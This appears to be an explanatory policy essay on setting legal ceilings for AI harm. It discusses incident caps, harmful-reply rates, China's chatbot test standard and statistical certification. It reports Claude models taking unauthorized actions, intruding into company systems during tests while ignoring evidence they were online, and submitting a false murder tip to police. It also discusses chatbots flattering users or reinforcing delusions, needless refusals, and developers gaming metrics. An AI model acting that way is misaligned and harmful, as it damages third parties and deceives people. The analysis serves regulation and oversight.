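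A legal definition could remove some of this arbitrariness, but each way of counting has a drawback. If the law counts underlying errors, a single mistake that exposes a thousand companies is only one incident, whereas if it counts victims, that mistake could use up a decade's allowance. Aviation authorities record both, counting a plane crash as one accident and the deaths separately. An AI regulator could do the same, using the number of errors to judge how well a developer learns and the number of victims to judge how much harm the developer caused.

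The regulator would also need a rule for dating incidents. Anthropic's first three cases go back as far as April, but the company did not say exactly when each took place, so the editors used the disclosure date of July 30. They dated the January case to September 9. Dated this way, an intrusion in December could easily count toward the following year's cap.

### Developer or tester

Anthropic trained the models and Irregular built the test environment. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says both could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. The AI Incident Database names Anthropic as the developer and both companies as deployers.

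If the cap applied to whoever deployed the model, Irregular might have the worst record in the industry, because its tests were also involved in Google's case and, according to the OECD's monitor, those of OpenAI and Meta. Such a cap would draw attention to the faulty environment but ignore the models' own behavior. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet. A better-behaved model would have stopped even with the connection open, as the research model eventually did.

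If incidents during testing counted against the developer, it would have a reason to choose its testers carefully, but also to test less or avoid realistic tests. The problem is worse when the tester is a government. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model's internet access was intentional. If such incidents counted toward the ceiling, the developer would have good reason to refuse government testers access to its models.

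It seems fairest to hold both companies responsible for a test incident and count it in full on each company's record. A regulator could also count test incidents separately from those in public use. Anthropic ran these models without the safeguards it puts on its released products, and says those safeguards would have blocked the intrusions. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often the public product breaks into companies.

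### How incidents come to light

None of the companies whose systems Claude entered is known to have complained. Anthropic reached two of the first three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without Anthropic's search, the number of reported incidents would probably have stayed at zero.

That search began on July 23, covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including the transcript of the January case. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. Its total had risen from zero to three and then to four without its models attacking anyone new.

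A smaller case shows how long an incident can go unnoticed even when it involves the police. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the site's form, saying it might have information about a killing. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

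The tip went unreported for 81 days, though a police department is presumably better than most organizations at investigating. The department's spam filter caught the tip, so no detective was misled and there was nothing to investigate. But the filter also hid the evidence that an AI system was sending false information to the police. Only Anthropic had the transcript showing where the tip came from.

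It is also unclear whether the tip should count. Nobody acted on it, but a false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, so it looks like a near miss. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of unintended action, including the submission of sensitive forms, and calls their real-world impact minimal. A developer facing a cap would be tempted to describe the impact of almost every near miss as minimal.

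### Why a raw count misleads

Suppose that Developer A has 20 incidents in 10 billion sessions and Developer B has five in 100 million. Under a cap of ten incidents, A breaks the law and B complies. But A's rate is two incidents per billion sessions and B's is 50 per billion, so a session with B's model is 25 times as likely to end in an incident. If A's penalty led all its users to switch to B, the same 10 billion sessions would produce about 500 incidents.

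Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for crashes gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.1 incidents per billion sessions for A and about 16 to 117 for B.

However, differences in detection could explain the gap in reported rates. If A noticed only 2 percent of its incidents and B noticed half, their true rates would both be 100 per billion. Detection rates could easily differ that much between a developer that searches 481 million transcripts and one that waits for complaints.

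Dividing incidents by exposure also requires the right denominator. Anthropic's first search found six runs with intrusions among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its wider search covered seven such runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because Anthropic added transcripts from work in which Claude had little opportunity to attack anyone. The first rate is closer to what a regulator should want because it covers only tests in which Claude could have reached the internet.

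The runs that led to intrusions each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which gave Claude far more opportunity to do damage than a short chat would. Hours of work would therefore probably be a better unit than sessions for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own.

### Repairing the count

A regulator could give more weight to worse incidents, for example one point for a nuisance such as the false tip, ten for a break-in and 1,000 for a death. This would stop trivial cases from using up a developer's allowance. But the weights would be political judgments, and developers would argue about categories instead of counts. Early judgments of severity can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior matches what their makers intend. By September it had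 concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Weights would be more reliable if they depended on facts an outsider can check, such as the number of people injured or systems entered.

Fines for hiding incidents would help only if they were very large. Suppose that exceeding the cap costs a developer $50 million and that regulators discover one in 20 hidden incidents. Hiding the incident that would break the cap is then cheaper, on average, than reporting it unless the fine for concealment exceeds $1 billion. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A fine for concealment also would not apply to a developer that had avoided learning about its incidents, because it would know of none to hide.

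The law would therefore have to require developers to look. It could specify which records they must keep, how much they must search and how often. An outside auditor could then repeat part of the search and estimate how much the developer had missed. Ecologists do something similar when they count fish: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the first search finds *a* incidents, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is:

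*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*

Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its wider search found four, including the same three. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that the first search found three-quarters of the incidents and the second found them all. This is too optimistic because the method assumes that the two searches are independent, but Anthropic conducted both and could have missed the same hard-to-recognize incident each time. With so few cases, one more would also change the estimate considerably. A better second search would be one by METR, which has agreed to investigate the intrusions and has wide access to Anthropic's transcripts.

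A regulator with an estimate of this kind could cap the estimated total instead of the reported total. A developer that found and reported nearly everything would then gain nothing by searching less. This would be the most useful fix, but it requires outsiders to search large numbers of private transcripts, and it works badly for rare events.

### Whether a cap rewards not looking

The argument against a cap on counts is that a developer can meet it by searching less for incidents. Developers hold the evidence, victims often don't notice, and a more thorough search finds more incidents. Making models safer would also keep a developer under the cap, but that is difficult, while searching less saves money. Under a cap of three incidents a year, Anthropic would have complied in July and broken the law in August because it kept looking.

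A defender of caps could answer that aviation has both strict safety requirements and honest reporting. US airlines must immediately notify federal investigators of accidents, and the authorities publish accident rates per flight hour. NASA separately runs a confidential system in which pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes. NASA removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Aviation authorities judge safety by the accidents and learn from the confidential reports, so a pilot who admits a mistake doesn't raise the airline's accident rate.

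The number of reports can rise sharply when people stop fearing punishment, so a rise does not necessarily mean that harm has increased. In 2001, Denmark protected air traffic controllers who reported their own errors, and reports to its air navigation service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900.

US rules on medical devices provide a different safeguard by requiring two parties to report. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must separately report deaths that a device may have caused. A hospital's report can therefore reveal a death that the manufacturer failed to report. Even so, the agency warns against using the number of reports to compare the safety of devices, because reporting is incomplete and nobody knows how many times each device was used.

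No-fault reporting would suit AI developers well. Anthropic says it approached its July incidents in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem", a common practice among software engineers in which a team looks for the causes of a failure without punishing whoever made the mistake. A government could protect such disclosures and not count them toward any cap. Second reporters are harder to find, but they do exist. For example, PyPI's security systems removed Claude's package without any help from Anthropic. Software registries, cloud companies and the operators of government websites could report suspicious activity to the agency that receives developers' reports, so that it could compare the two.

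The aviation model depends on crashes being hard to hide, but an AI developer could have concealed all four of the Claude intrusions. A similar cap for AI would have to cover only harms that outsiders are bound to notice, such as a death or a power grid failure, so it would not have counted the 2026 intrusions. It would also need usage data to turn the count into a rate, and investigators would still have to show that a particular model caused the harm.

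## A ceiling on the rate of harmful conversations

Chatbot companies have the usage data that incident databases lack. OpenAI has used its logs to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis and, more recently, how often its models reply to them badly. The rate of bad replies is probably the closest thing to a crash rate that a chatbot company has published. A government could set a ceiling on that rate, but OpenAI currently decides what counts as a bad reply, grades the replies and chooses which conversations to sample.

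### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of unusual emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, this comes to 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third. Some people belong to more than one group, so these numbers can't be added to get a total.

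OpenAI also announced that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 to 80 percent, depending on the topic, but it gave no rates from before or after the update. A 65 percent cut could mean a fall from 1,000 such replies to 350 or from 20 to 7, so nobody could tell from these percentages whether ChatGPT would meet a ceiling.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reported absolute rates of harmful replies. The researchers used an AI grader to check replies in about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations with four of OpenAI's GPT-5 "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. They counted replies that gave unsafe help with self-harm, reinforced delusional or manic beliefs, or encouraged a harmful dependence on the chatbot.

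| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs, October 2025 | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs, October 2025 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Bad replies per 100,000, GPT-5.2 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| Bad replies per 100,000, GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 32.1 |

Replies that encouraged emotional reliance became about two and a half times as common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, a change too large to be likely due to chance. The fall in bad replies about self-harm is less certain. The GPT-5.4 sample held about 700,000 conversations, so a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 means about 26 bad replies, and the exact Poisson method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. If a government had set a ceiling of five per 100,000, GPT-5.4's measured rate would have been below it, but its true rate could still have been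 above it.

To show that the rate is below five per 100,000, OpenAI would only have to grade more replies. If the measured rate stayed at 3.7, doubling the sample would bring the top of the confidence interval below five. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, enough to produce the extra replies in less than a minute. At that volume, a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would mean more than 90,000 bad replies about self-harm every day, if the rest of ChatGPT's traffic resembled the sample.

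OpenAI's figures for later models are harder to use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model in July, forecasts that the share of replies breaking the company's mental health rules would fall from 0.03 percent with GPT-5.5 to 0.02 percent with GPT-5.6. Those rates equal 30 and 20 per 100,000, several times the 5.2 that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. The later models may be worse, but OpenAI had since changed its measurement pipeline, and it warns that its new figures for GPT-5.5 can't be compared with its earlier ones. A regulator would have to freeze the grader, or run the old and new graders side by side whenever the company changed it.

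For its Instant models, the default in ChatGPT, OpenAI has reported whether harmful replies became more or less common, but not how often they occur. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes early measurements on live users as having "wide error bars". In May 2026, experiments on live users showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better scores on deliberately difficult conversations, but warns against reading the scores for teenagers as estimates of how often failures happen.

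In a January 2026 study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic researchers found that the model could seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. This rate can't be ranked against OpenAI's rates because the harm is different and the unit is a conversation instead of a reply.

### Distress, bad replies and injuries

A ceiling could apply to the number of distressed users, the number of bad replies they receive or the number of people who come to harm. OpenAI's best-known figure, 1.2 million people a week, is a count of distressed users and would make a poor target. Most of these people would presumably have been in distress even without ChatGPT. A company could most easily lower the count by making its chatbot so unwelcoming that distressed users stopped confiding in it, which could leave some of them with nobody to tell.

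A government ultimately wants to prevent injuries, but these depend on many things besides the chatbot, such as whether a friend calls that evening or a hospital has a free bed. The company also seldom learns what happened after the conversation ended. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

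Bad replies are mostly under the developer's control. The developer trains the model, writes its guidelines, and can send sensitive conversations to a safer model, although some users work hard to get around the safeguards. Bad replies also can't be fully separated from users' distress, because a chatbot that flatters people or agrees with their delusions may cause some of the distress it later has to respond to. Even so, a ceiling on bad replies would push a company to work on what it can best improve.

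The bad-reply rate is a proxy, so its value depends on what counts as bad. The October 2025 announcement counted as bad any reply that didn't fully comply with OpenAI's desired behavior, while Williams and colleagues counted only unsafe replies. A model that answered every mention of suicide with a phone number and then refused to continue would do well under the narrower definition, though it might do little for the person. Clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a regulator couldn't settle the definition just by asking experts. The regulator would probably need a written standard with worked examples and a separate limit on needless refusals.

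### When most of the flags are wrong

Nobody can read 800 million people's conversations, so companies use classifiers, which are models trained to flag conversations of a certain kind. When such conversations are rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the classifier's error rate is tiny.

Suppose that 0.15 percent of users really do show signs of suicidal planning. A classifier catches 90 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.8 percent of everyone else (its specificity). The share of users it flags is:

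0.0015 × 0.90 + 0.9985 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0033

The classifier is excellent by most standards, yet it flags 0.33 percent of users, more than twice the true share, and about 60 percent of its flags are false alarms.

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for use with medical screening tests. If *p* is the share flagged, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the true share is:

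*π* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Putting in 0.33 percent, 90 percent and 99.8 percent gives back 0.15 percent. The trouble is that the answer depends heavily on the specificity, which someone has to estimate:

| Specificity assumed | Corrected share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.26% | 2.1 million |
| 99.8% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| 99.7% | 0.04% | 0.3 million |
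| 99.6% | Below zero | Impossible |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate could lower the estimate to 0.3 million people or raise it to 2.1 million. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If the classifier caught 80 percent of real cases and the analyst assumed 90, the corrected share would be 0.15 percent instead of the true 0.17.

OpenAI compares detecting these conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and it warns that its estimates may change significantly. But it didn't publish its classifier's sensitivity or specificity with the October figures, or explain whether it had corrected the figures for the classifier's errors. The 0.15 percent could therefore be a good estimate, or it could be much too high or too low.

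To measure specificity precisely enough, reviewers would need to check about 770,000 conversations from users who were not in crisis, assuming a value of 99.8 percent and a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Checking the flagged cases would take far less work. If reviewers read 1,000 of them and found 40 percent genuine, they would know that about 0.135 percent of all users were correctly flagged, give or take 0.01 percentage points. They would still have to estimate how many cases the classifier missed, which they could do by sampling most heavily from the conversations it almost flagged.

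Bad replies are rarer than distressed users, so grading errors distort their measured rate even more. If the true rate were 3.7 per 100,000, a grader that wrongly flagged one good reply in 1,000 would produce a rate of about 104 per 100,000, and nearly all the flagged replies would be good ones. Even one wrong flag per 100,000 would inflate the rate by more than a quarter. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but the GPT-5.6 card warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behavior. A ceiling should apply only to a rate that humans have corrected by reviewing the flagged replies.

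### Users, conversations or messages

Each of the exposure units available for a chatbot can hide something or be inflated:

| Exposure unit | How a company could dilute the rate | What the rate would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly user | Attract people who ask one question and leave | Repeated bad replies to the same person |
| Conversation | Start a new chat after every pause | The greater danger of very long chats |
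| Message | Split one answer into several short ones | How many people the bad replies reached |

A service with a million users might send 30 million replies in a week, 300 of them harmful. If 300 people received one harmful reply each, the rate is one per 100,000 replies, and 30 in every 100,000 users are affected. If ten people received 30 each, the rate per reply is the same, but only one in every 100,000 users is affected. Thirty harmful replies to one person in a crisis are probably more dangerous than one reply each to 30 people, yet the service could more easily stay under a per-user ceiling if its harmful replies went to fewer people.

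A rate per user also depends on the period it covers. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users show suicidal signs in a given week. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.15 percent, if they are the same people every week, to almost 8 percent, if they are different people every week.

Another drawback of counting messages is that a reply may look harmless until someone reads it alongside an earlier chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which a user shows signs of harmful intent in one conversation and makes a related, innocent-looking request in another. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes to connect the two. A grader that sees only the later conversation would mark the reply as safe.

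Changes in the mix of uses can also move the rate, even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. Writing fell from 34 to 21 percent of ChatGPT requests after July 2024, and practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). If bad replies occurred ten times per 100,000 in advice and once per 100,000 in everything else, growth in advice from 20 to 28 percent of use would raise the overall rate by about a quarter without any change in the model. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when the next model arrived, although OpenAI's adjustments between releases may account for part of the weekly variation.

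If the ceiling counted only conversations in which a user shows signs of crisis, a company couldn't lower its rate by attracting more people who want help with spreadsheets. The ceiling might allow, say, ten bad replies per 1,000 messages that show suicidal thinking. The company could still lower its rate artificially by stretching its definition of a crisis to include mild sadness, which is easy to answer well, so the regulator would have to control that definition too.

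OpenAI's published figures don't yet allow a calculation of how often its models reply badly to messages that show signs of self-harm, psychosis or mania, or emotional reliance. Dividing GPT-5.4's rate of bad replies by the share of messages that showed these signs in October 2025 gives failure rates of 7 percent for self-harm, 52 percent for psychosis or mania, and 107 percent for emotional reliance. The two sets of figures come from different months, models and definitions, and a model can encourage emotional reliance in someone who hasn't shown any. A regulator would need both figures from the same sample.

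### Whether the chatbot caused the death

Families have begun asking courts to decide whether chatbots caused particular deaths. AI Humanist's *I'll help you with it* describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 and whose parents allege that ChatGPT assisted and encouraged him. Their wrongful-death suit names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued in court that Raine had thought about suicide for years and that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. Megan Garcia had earlier sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on what caused his death.

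A transcript can show what the model wrote, but not what would have happened without it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Without ChatGPT, she might have told one of them, or no one. Her case also shows a limit of the bad-reply rate, because a chatbot could follow its guidelines in every message and still make it easier for someone to avoid the people who could help.

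A count of deaths among users would be no better as a target. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about nine per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died at that rate, about 72,000 would die by suicide each year, or roughly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. A product that raised the risk by 1 percent would add about 720 deaths a year. Nobody could detect that increase in the total, since suicide rates move by more than 1 percent for many other reasons. Lawsuits can't reveal how many deaths the chatbot caused either, because they include only deaths where a family found the conversations and sued.

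The most convincing design would be a randomized rollout. Companies already test new models on some users before others, so a company could choose at random who receives a safer version first. Health authorities could then compare hospital visits for self-harm in the two groups, using the records of people who had agreed to share them. Comparing heavy users with light users would not settle whether the chatbot caused the harm, because people may turn to a chatbot more when they are already getting worse.

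Such a study would need to follow about 16 million people in each group for a year to detect a 10 percent difference in suicides from a base of ten per 100,000 a year (with the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power). If hospital visits for self-harm were ten times as common, a study of those would need 1.6 million people per group, or 20 million if the rollout lasted only a month. ChatGPT has enough users, but that many seem unlikely to agree to share their medical records, so a first study would probably have to measure something even more common, such as calls to crisis lines.

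The rollout would compare two versions of a model, so it would not show how having a chatbot compares with having none. That may be enough for a regulator. If a version with half as many bad replies also led to fewer hospital visits, that would justify using the bad-reply rate as a proxy for harm, and the government could use the size of the effect to decide how low to set the ceiling.

### How social media companies measure prevalence

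Social media companies faced a similar problem several years earlier. They used to publish the number of posts they had removed, which, like incident counts, rose when they searched harder. Facebook began estimating prevalence instead, which is the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. It takes a random sample of views and has reviewers label the posts. In late 2020 it estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. YouTube publishes a similar figure for all violations of its rules, which was 16 to 18 per 10,000 views at about the same time.

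Prevalence is a better basis for a ceiling than removals because a company can't lower it by putting less effort into finding harmful content. But it still depends on the company's own rules, so the measured prevalence of hate speech would fall immediately if a platform stopped classing some content as hate speech. Governments have generally made platforms report on harmful content without capping how common it may be.

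A harm can also be rare per view but common among users, because each person views so many posts and messages. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer, told the US Senate in 2023 about an internal survey in which 13 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. A chatbot regulator could survey users as well as sample conversations, asking a random group whether a chatbot had ever discouraged them from getting help.

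### What an auditor could check

Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine its enforcement figures, and EY concluded in 2022 that the company had stated them fairly. The audit covered how the figures were calculated, not whether Meta's rules were sensible. An auditor of chatbots could start with the same limited task. It could work inside the company's systems, draw its own random sample, rerun the grader and take away only totals, not transcripts.

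To test sensitivity, clinicians could write realistic conversations that contain signs of a crisis, and the auditor could add them to the sample and count how many the classifier catches. Testing for false alarms requires people to read some real conversations, with identifying details removed. The sample could be small. According to the summary of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a tiny group at OpenAI that searches through millions of messages can't keep up, but an auditor needs to read only a few thousand to estimate a rate.

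Privacy rules leave a more serious gap in the data. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and products that other firms build on OpenAI's models. Someone in a crisis might well choose a Temporary Chat for its privacy, so the sample could miss the people at greatest risk. A company could also lower its official rate by steering sensitive conversations into an excluded category. A law could close this gap by letting an automated grader run on all traffic and report only totals, though some users would object to any scanning of chats they had marked as private.

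Auditors without access to the logs can do much less. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute for the logs by having their models answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers donated in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. A true rate of 3.7 per 100,000 could easily look like nine, so the method is too crude to enforce a ceiling of five. It may have some use as a warning, since comparing WildChat estimates for two models picked out the better one 64 percent of the time.

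Outsiders can also pose as users. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens this way and called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that the chatbot's system for warning parents had not worked. Tests like these can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often it fails for real teenagers, because the testers choose the conversations.

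Some replies may be too rare to measure this way. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the company's forecasting method at about one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, a reply that rare would still occur 12,500 times daily. Forecasts can also be far off for more common behavior. Williams and colleagues predicted that 10.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies would encourage emotional reliance, and the real rate was three times higher. A regulator would do better to enforce the ceiling on a model's behavior after release, and to check within the first weeks.

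## Pass rates on government safety tests

A required pass rate on a safety test is probably the cheapest limit for a government to set, because the regulator needs only access to the model and a list of questions. To check how often a chatbot replies badly to real users, it would need the company's logs. China has already set several pass rates. Under one of its national standards, chatbots should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones.

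Attribution is easy in a test because the tester knows which model wrote each answer. But a test score is a proxy measure, and showing that a better score means less harm requires other evidence.

### The numbers in China's standard

The limits come from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation in 2026. The standard builds on an earlier technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), and mainly covers public services that could shape opinion or mobilize people. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, and some of the companies that helped draft it also take the test.

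| What the test checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Companies write the question banks themselves and must update them at least once a month. People check one sample of the model's answers and software checks another, and the model must reach the 90 percent mark on both.

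Pairing the two refusal limits is a good idea because a model that refused everything would pass the first but fail the second. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, subjects that a nervous developer might otherwise make its model avoid.

The 90 percent mark is weaker because it pools all 31 risks. A risk with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 will supply about 25 questions in a sample of 1,000. A model could fail all of the roughly 75 questions on three such risks and still pass. A rude remark about someone's home region is also weighted the same as an answer that promotes terrorism.

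These numbers have limited legal force. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not mandatory, and the two refusal limits appear only in an appendix of reference methods. Binding regulations from 2023 require the companies to undergo a security assessment, and the standard gives regulators a way to carry one out.

### Whose idea of harm

Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine more concern discrimination. The main question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of these 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. The list does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks by name.

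A study in PNAS Nexus found that Chinese models were more likely than foreign ones to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *China’s AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*. The tests may be one reason, but Chinese models are also trained on text from a web that the government has already censored. A chatbot that refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would probably score well on the Chinese government's tests, though many people elsewhere would consider the refusal itself harmful. Another government could use the same testing method without adopting China's list of harms, but it would have to justify its own list.

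### Who runs the tests

Companies first test their own models, then file the results and the question set with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, the company then creates accounts through which provincial officials can test the model before launch, although some of the lawyers said the regulator had outsourced this work. If officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. One lawyer said it was not really possible to fail, though some companies may repeat this process for a long time. The interviews predate the current standard, and the lawyers said the process kept changing.

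The Cyberspace Administration of China had approved 190 models by August 2024. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* notes that Apple Intelligence was added to the list in July. But the regulator publishes only the services that pass, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate or tell whether a model scored 95 percent or 99. Officials also haven't disclosed the test questions.

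The standard sets a 90 percent mark for safe answers on a bank of 2,000 questions and a 95 percent mark for refusals on a smaller bank of forbidden questions. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, simplifies this to 2,000 questions of which a chatbot must refuse 95 percent.

Less is known about enforcement after launch. Chinese authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), but that figure doesn't show whether any service had fallen below its pass marks. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

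### Passing by luck

Suppose that a model refuses 93 percent of all the forbidden questions a tester might ask, so it deserves to fail. On a random sample of 300 it should wrongly answer 21 on average, but it passes if it answers 15 or fewer. The binomial distribution gives the chance of that:

*P*(pass) = Σ C(300, *k*) × 0.07^*k* × 0.93^(300−*k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 15, ≈ 0.103

The model has about a 10 percent chance of passing once. If the company can take the test ten times, with new questions each time, the chance that it passes at least once is:

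1 − (1 − 0.103)^10 ≈ 0.66

A model that falls short of the standard has roughly a two-thirds chance of passing at least once in ten tries, even if it doesn't improve between them. A model that refuses 96 percent of forbidden questions meets the standard, but would still fail by chance about 15 percent of the time.

In China's official test rounds, companies adjust their models between attempts, so a later pass may reflect real improvement. The calculation applies more directly to a company's own tests, which it could repeat before filing the best result.

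A larger sample would solve most of this problem. With 1,000 questions, the 93 percent model would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing on any one try and about a 6 percent chance of passing at least once in ten. A regulator could also combine the results of every attempt by the same version of a model. Ten attempts at 300 questions would then count as one test of 3,000, which the model would be much less likely to pass by luck.

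The pass mark could also require statistical confidence. A model would have to wrongly answer no more than eight of the 300 questions to show with 95 percent confidence that its true refusal rate is at least 95 percent. A model with a true refusal rate of 98 percent would fail this test about 15 percent of the time, so companies would need to aim well above the legal minimum.

### Certifying a failure rate

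In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose a more rigorous version of such a test. They divide it into two stages so that engineers don't end up deciding how much risk the public should accept.

In the first stage, a public authority chooses the highest acceptable probability of failure, written *δ*, and the range of inputs over which it applies, written *ε*. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some accidents in exchange for faster travel. Their example for *δ* comes from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

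In the second stage, a tester estimates the system's failure rate without needing to see inside it. Levy and Perl illustrate this with a car's emergency braking system, which must recognize pedestrians:

1. The tester takes a photograph that the system classifies correctly and makes many altered copies, adding glare, scratches or electronic noise within the range *ε*.
2. For each copy, the tester records how much confidence the system gives to its most likely wrong answer.
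3. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, the tester uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
4. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error. The system passes if the total is no higher than *δ*.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. For a margin *t* and a chance *α* of being wrong, the number of samples required is:

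*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*t*²)

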